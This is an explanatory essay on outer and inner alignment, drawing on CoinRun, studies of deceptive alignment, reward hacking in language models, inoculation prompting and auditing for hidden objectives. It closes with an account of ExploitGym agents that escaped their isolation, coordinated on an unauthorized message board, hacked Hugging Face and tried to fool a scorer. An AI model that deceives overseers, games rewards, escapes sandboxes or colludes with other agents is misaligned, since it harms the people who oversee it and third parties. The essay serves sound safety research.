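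Sometimes the training rewards already distinguish the intended goal from the one a program learns. In another of their experiments, a program earned points for collecting apples and none for picking up shields, which it could use against monsters that chased it. One version trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was usually useful. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Although only apples had earned points in training, overvaluing shields made little difference to its performance over 25 steps. A version trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

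Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which training cannot separate two goals even though the data show which one is rewarded. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp and not on the button press. But a program that aims for light and one that aims for button presses both press the button as often as they can. Training selects programs by their behavior, so it does not favor either one. More data of this kind would not separate them. The designers would need a situation in which the two goals call for different actions.

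Another way to handle several possible solutions is to keep them all. Shah and colleagues suggest training a collection of models that fit the data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. The courier's models that fit the open-lid records disagree about the frosty evening, so a program using this method would ask her. The method can be too cautious if every model has to agree, and it can also fail silently if all the models share an inductive bias.

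### When the model's behavior depends on being tested

The CoinRun failure is easy to find once someone thinks of moving the coin. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical inner failure, *deceptive alignment*, that would be much harder to find because the model would behave well whenever it could be corrected.

In the example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The first two of its five runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training changes its objective to A. After training, nothing can change its objective. The robot has information about these rules.

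| Strategy | Training runs | Later runs | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

The robot serves its own objective better by going to A during training, so it scores perfectly in training and on any test it cannot tell apart from training.

This requires the model to have three things that the CoinRun networks did not need: an objective that extends beyond the current run, a representation of the fact that training would change that objective, and some way to tell when the threat of correction has passed. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would produce such a model. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it could. In their account, a capable model with enough varied training would come to contain an accurate description of the base objective, but that description might remain part of its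 knowledge of the world and never become its goal.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models. One does the task as its designers intended, while the other pursues a different goal but acts well because bad behavior would get it shut down. Both behave identically throughout training, so even a flawless objective gives them the same score.

Suppose someone adds a line to the rod program so that it prints sin(πx), with a small error proportional to h², when the heater strength is π² sin(πx), and prints nonsense otherwise. The program would pass the test that uses sin(πx) as the manufactured solution, but an engineer could catch the change by choosing a different solution or reading the code. A deceptively aligned model would be like a program that detected every test an engineer was likely to choose and whose code nobody could read.

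Statistics can't solve this problem, because good test results carry over only to inputs from the same distribution. If the model can detect any difference between testing and use, the two distributions differ in the feature that controls its behavior, so even ten thousand good test results would not bound its error in use.

Developers could search for situations in which the model's objective and theirs favor different behavior, and train the model on those. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to become exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex, because the number of simpler objectives to rule out grows. During this training, a misaligned model could also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

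Inspecting the network's internal workings seems more promising. Shah and colleagues point out that a deceptive model must in some sense represent the fact that its designers would not want what it is doing, or it would have no reason to hide its behavior. Inspectors can look for that representation, which they could not do with a character that simply runs right. But if developers select models by what the inspection finds, they may end up with a model that deceives the inspectors too.

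### Can anyone separate the two checks?

The discussion so far has assumed that we can ask about the objective and the learned model separately. Philosophers have debated a similar assumption about simulations. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss held that simulations raise no new problems about knowledge, because the questions divide in two. In their view, whether the model represents its target is a familiar question about modeling, and whether the computed solution is close enough to the true one is a mathematical question.

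Eric Winsberg disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that modelers often adjust the equations and the method of calculation together, by trial and error, until the combination works. How close a solution has to be also depends on what the simulation is for.

For example, at h = 0.1 the rod program gives 1.00827 in the middle, where the true solution is 1. Suppose a modeler measures exactly 1 there on a real rod and lowers the heater strength in the equation by 0.8% to compensate. The output now matches the measurement, but the equation is wrong and the program solves it inaccurately. If someone then verifies the program by refining the grid, the output moves toward 0.992, away from the measurement.

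The short training run with the loophole works in the same way. The objective is wrong, but the character still gets the coin because training falls short of the objective's optimum, and better training would make the character's behavior worse.

Winsberg's argument is convincing about large simulations, where a much finer grid is impractical and few measurements exist. The distinction is still useful, because refining the grid is how the modeler could discover that two errors were canceling. If she knows which error is which, she knows to restore the heater strength before she buys a faster computer.

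The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more radical objection to the outer/inner division in 2022. He argues that a reward or loss is a tool for shaping the model, as a chisel shapes a statue, rather than a statement of the goals the model should have. It need not resemble those goals. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifted paws are not the trainer's goal, but the treats lead to the behavior she wants.

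On this view, outer alignment is unnecessary, because the reward does not have to capture the goal. Inner alignment may even be harmful, because a model whose goal was to get high scores from an evaluator would have an incentive to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and a highly capable one would probably find some. Turner would rather have a model whose goal is the intended outcome itself. He adds that human values did not arise by inner alignment. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, for example, is not maximizing the output of his brain's reward system.

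If Turner is right, the comparison with governing equations loses its basis, because designers would not be seeking a model that solves the objective. Hubinger has conceded part of this. He later said the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to presume that the way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss and then a model that optimizes it. His training stories avoid that presumption by starting with a description of the desired model.

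Critics accepted the view of reward as a chisel but doubted that it makes the problem easier. They argued that if the reward shapes the model only indirectly, designers have less control over the result than they thought. Errors in the reward also still matter, because a reward that is systematically wrong about some situations will push the model toward something unintended. Rohin Shah compares the view of training as optimization to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. Turner himself is happy to reward a chess program for winning and leave the rest to training. CoinRun seems to support both sides. The reward did not become the network's goal, but the researchers could say what had gone wrong because they compared the network's behavior with the reward.

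Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as a brain does, keeps the division between outer and inner alignment but shows that the two can conflict. In the systems he considers, one component computes the actual reward and another learns to predict a plan's reward. The system carries out plans with high predicted reward. Outer alignment means the reward matches the designers' intentions, and inner alignment means the predictions match the reward.

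Suppose the courier's route-planning software is capable enough to evaluate plans that alter its own score. A day's work without tampering brings 40 points, and changing the stored number brings a million. Inner alignment by definition requires the software to predict these scores accurately, and if it does, it will rate changing the number above doing the work. An update that made it rate tampering highly would therefore improve its inner alignment but make the software worse.

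The objective could be taken as the rule, "one point for each punctual parcel", rather than the number in memory. A prediction of what the rule would award then gives tampering no points. The definition still works on this reading, but training adjusts the software according to the number in memory. The rule and the number always agree as long as nobody tampers, so the feedback fits both, just as it fitted both the coin and the wall.

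Byrnes still considers the division an excellent starting point, but he doesn't expect the two halves to have separate solutions. He thinks tools for reading a model's internal workings could let designers compare its goals with their intentions without going through the reward.

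## Language-model experiments that separate the objective from what was learned

In CoinRun, researchers kept the reward the same and moved the coin. Since 2025, researchers have made similar comparisons with language models by changing the reward, or by changing only the instructions or the choice of training examples. It is harder to diagnose what a language model has learned because it often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and training can strengthen habits in the reasoning that do not show in the answers.

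### Changing the reward

The easiest failures to diagnose come from rewards that leave out what the developers want. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about charts with a reward that depended only on the format of its answers. The reward grew 4.7-fold, but accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer itself, accuracy rose more than four times as much per unit of reward. A check that training had optimized the format-only reward would have passed, so this is a clear case of outer misspecification.

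*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares several rewards on a task that has an exact reward. The model has to explain decisions by citing the features that led to them. Its average score on held-out cases started at 0.731, and 150 steps of training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

Other runs used a weaker check that tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. In one case three features were sufficient, but the model cited eight. Any list that includes those three passes, so padding the list is a safe way to pass. This is another example of outer misspecification, and a high score on the weaker check would not reveal it.

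Rewarding only the outcome caused a different problem. The model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score drifted to 0.714. In this case a check on the optimization would have detected the problem, because training had hardly begun to work.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that developers can't find a faulty reward by studying the training record, even if it includes every prompt, response and score, along with the model's weights and gradients. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker scores the answers. Suppose the checker accepts two programs, A and B. Whether both are correct or B is a cheat, the checker gives the same scores, so training takes the same steps and leaves the same record. The argument assumes that the record contains no other information about which answers are correct. Someone who reads program B and recognizes the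 cheat is adding such information.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

*Reward hacking* usually means getting credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend, and people often assume that models learn it from a faulty reward. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to hack from examples in which every final answer was honest.

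They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one test case gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those particular inputs as a special case, which counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. With this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time.
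2. They kept only honest answers, using a second language model as a judge and inspecting the data by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the added instruction and trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers, as if it had given them in response to the problem alone.
4. They measured how often the trained model hacked on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers instead left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking became less common.

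The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest answers. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one of them, a test case gives 10 as the largest of three numbers when the largest is 30. The reasoning includes a plan to return the first number in some cases to satisfy the test, but the program that follows simply returns the largest number. The training loss covered the whole response, so the model learned to reproduce this kind of reasoning as well as the program.

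Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than a copy trained with the instruction left in, so the effect can't depend entirely on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini picks up from its own writing.

This failure differs from the one in CoinRun because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of training responses would never hack, because none of those responses contains a hack. The model that hacked had therefore not minimized expected loss, so verification could in principle have found the fault.

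In practice the gap would be too small to see. A language model's usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded text. If the model hacks with probability q where the correct distribution never does, its expected loss per response is above the minimum by at least

−log(1 − q).

For q = 0.1, this is 0.105, or about 0.0005 per token over a response of 200 tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the lowest loss a language model could reach had a standard error of 0.03, almost sixty times larger. Measuring the hacking directly is far easier, but someone has to think of doing it.

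One reader of the study predicted that much longer training on honest answers would reduce the hacking, perhaps to zero. That result would fit this diagnosis, but Azarbal and colleagues do not report trying it. They also did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the cause more directly. They found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think it explains why leading models hack today.

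Alex Turner mentored the project and suggested that training might go wrong even with perfect labels. He sees the result as support for his view of reward as a chisel, because the reasoning behind a rewarded answer shaped the model along with the answer itself. Another commenter accepted that training strengthens the reasoning in the text, but pointed out that the model might learn to produce the same text through a different internal computation.

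### Misbehavior far from the coding tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of coding rewards that models could exploit. Its main finding, as summarized in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), was that models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's production training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces much broader bad behavior.

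The hacking is outer misspecification, because training rewarded it. The misbehavior elsewhere is harder to classify. A model that cheated on coding tasks and behaved well everywhere else would have earned the same reward on those tasks, so earning that reward did not require misbehaving elsewhere. Something in the model's inductive bias must have linked the cheating to the other misbehavior. But the case doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires all the training feedback to be correct.

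Checking whether the model had reached the optimum would have shown success on the coding tasks, but it would not have covered the unrelated tests. Correcting the reward would have removed the immediate cause of the damage, but a developer who knew only that the reward was faulty could not have inferred the damage's extent.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for the same effect outside a company's production system. They found some of it, but at low rates.

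### Asking for the bad behavior during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes what a model learns from bad examples without correcting the examples. Developers add an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior, and remove the instruction when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings, training the models to imitate recorded answers:

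| Model | What the training answers did | What the added instruction asked for | Behavior without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Passed the visible test by hard-coding its result | Code that works only on the given test | Less hacking, more correct programs |
| Llama 3 8B | Gave high scores only to restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance | Higher scores for those reviews | Recovered most of the accuracy lost to this false pattern, with the best instruction |
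| Gemma 2B | Agreed with users, who were always right in training | To treat the user as correct | Less agreement with wrong users, usually with slightly worse math |
| Qwen 2 7B | Wrote persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | A mean or harassing reply | Less abuse, slightly more persuasive replies |

In the coding setting, every training answer was a hack, but with two of the four instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked examples.

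The answers in the training data are the same with and without inoculation, but the prompts are different, and this changes which models fit the data:

| Model | Ordinary prompts, hacked answers | Prompts that ask for hacks, hacked answers | Ordinary prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hacks | Fits | Fits | Hacks |
| Hacks only when asked | Does not fit | Fits | Solves the problem |

Under ordinary training, the objective favors the model that always hacks, which is outer misspecification. Inoculation makes the two models tie by moving ordinary prompts outside the training distribution, so inductive bias determines how the model responds to them. A tie of this kind caused the failure in CoinRun, but here the developers create it on purpose because the alternative is an objective with the wrong optimum. Verification would find the same low loss for either model, so it could not show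 whether inoculation had worked.

Instructions that asked for hacks worked much better than unrelated ones, such as an instruction not to write code in C#. In most settings, the more bad behavior an instruction brought out before training, the more protection it gave, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In the math setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

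In the perfect-label experiment, the researchers generated answers with a prompt that encouraged hacking, then paired them with a more innocent prompt. Azarbal has also worked on a method that changes the prompts in the opposite direction, generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior and training the model on them under more permissive prompts.

A model that hacks only when asked still carries some risk, because developers do not control exactly what counts as asking. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight copies of GPT-4.1 that learned to write insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every training example. The trained models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under some other instructions, including a harmless one. (One of the test instructions repeated the training instruction, which openly asks for malice,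 so bad answers to that one are less surprising.)

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation phrase as a learned trigger and notes that a close paraphrase can have the same effect. As a remedy, it tries a further round of training in which the model is shown the phrase and trained to respond as it does without it.

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only on models trained to imitate recorded answers. Golechha and colleagues tried it in reinforcement learning, but a reply in the comments on their post acknowledges that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from the results.

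### Planting an objective for auditors to find

The researchers in these experiments knew which behavior to look for. The developers of a new model may not, so they need auditors who can discover an objective they haven't been told about. One way to test an auditing method is to train a model toward a hidden objective and ask auditors who don't know the objective to find it.

This resembles testing a solver with a manufactured solution, because the trainers know in advance what the auditors should find. A correct answer is evidence about what the model learned, not just about its training score. The test also has a similar limit, since finding one planted objective does not show that the method would find others. A planted objective may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident, particularly if the trainers used many examples to instill it.

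An audit's result also depends on what the auditors can see. Auditors investigating the GPT-4o-mini that Azarbal and colleagues trained would find no hacks if they saw only the final programs in its training data. If they also saw the reasoning, they would notice how often it mentioned passing tests. If they could only give the model new problems, they could measure its hacking but would have to guess the cause. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence unless the same method, with the same access, has found similar objectives before.

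### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gave each *agent* (a model working by itself with computer tools) a program to break into using a specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

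METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence for a faulty training reward comes from OpenAI's technical report. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup to copy the original into its submission, and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and also earned a reward. When OpenAI reviewed the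 reasoning from training runs that had contributed to the research model, it found that both cheating and this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on.

OpenAI would presumably want to take back those rewards, so they count as outer misspecification by Shah and colleagues' criterion. The boundary isn't always clear, though. OpenAI notes that most of the cheating was finding answers on public websites or in version history, and that developers often want a capable agent to find shortcuts.

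There is also evidence of misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which was a reasonable thing to reward. It believes that agents generalized from this training to communicating through improvised channels. Some did so during training, where further rewards reinforced the habit. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

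Many of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Impossible tasks resemble the CoinRun levels with a moved coin because an agent can pass them only by cheating, whereas it can pass a solvable task by doing what the designers intended.

The resemblance is incomplete because training had also included some tasks that agents could not do as intended, and had rewarded some agents that got around the obstacle. These rewards favored the wrong goal, whereas the CoinRun rewards had left open which goal was right. The July situation was also not entirely new to the research model, since part of its training had taken place while agents had an earlier message board and unintended internet access.

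The agents also behaved in ways that did not maximize their actual test scores. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the codes that served as proof of success, and according to METR, they could have passed by submitting them. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym, and their reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not included. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, while OpenAI describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions.

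This behavior was far from optimal under the real scorer, but a faulty training reward could still have caused it. If training had rewarded agents for passing by any available means, we would expect them to put a lot of effort into fooling a check they wrongly believed was real.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which looks more like misgeneralized teamwork than a search for individual reward. But agents acting as recruiters often picked others that had little of their working budget left, and told at least one that its score was already lost, so these recruits had little to lose by helping.

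*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues for the faulty-reward explanation of reward hacking in general. If developers add a reward model (a second model that scores the output) and a monitor that reads the reasoning, the combined score is a new reward with its own gaps. The trained model still maximizes the reward it gets, which differs from the one its developers want. This explanation fits the agent that copied the library well, and it is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to use more alignment reward models in training. It is less helpful for predicting which habits a model will carry into a test where its actions earn no training reward.

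Neither report can establish how much each cause contributed. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training. It had earlier called for inquiries into such incidents to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also could not run new tests on the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warns that this analysis was often unreliable. OpenAI shows that the bad behavior grew during training and that some of it earned rewards, but reports no comparison run in which those rewards were corrected.

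A better test would repeat the training with the faulty rewards corrected and the collaboration training kept, then repeat it with the faulty rewards kept and the collaboration training removed. *Steering RL Training* makes part of this comparison in a different setting, using one training environment with a loophole and another without. Until someone runs the full test on OpenAI's models, the evidence supports a faulty reward as one cause and makes misgeneralized teamwork a plausible second.

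OpenAI also found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. This is encouraging for users of those products, but a model can still behave well under one set of instructions and badly under another, as the inoculated copies of GPT-4.1 did.

A check during training of whether the model had reached the optimum would have counted the copied library and the altered timestamp as successes, because both earned the reward. After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed past training and test runs with its latest methods and found new examples of rewarded cheating.
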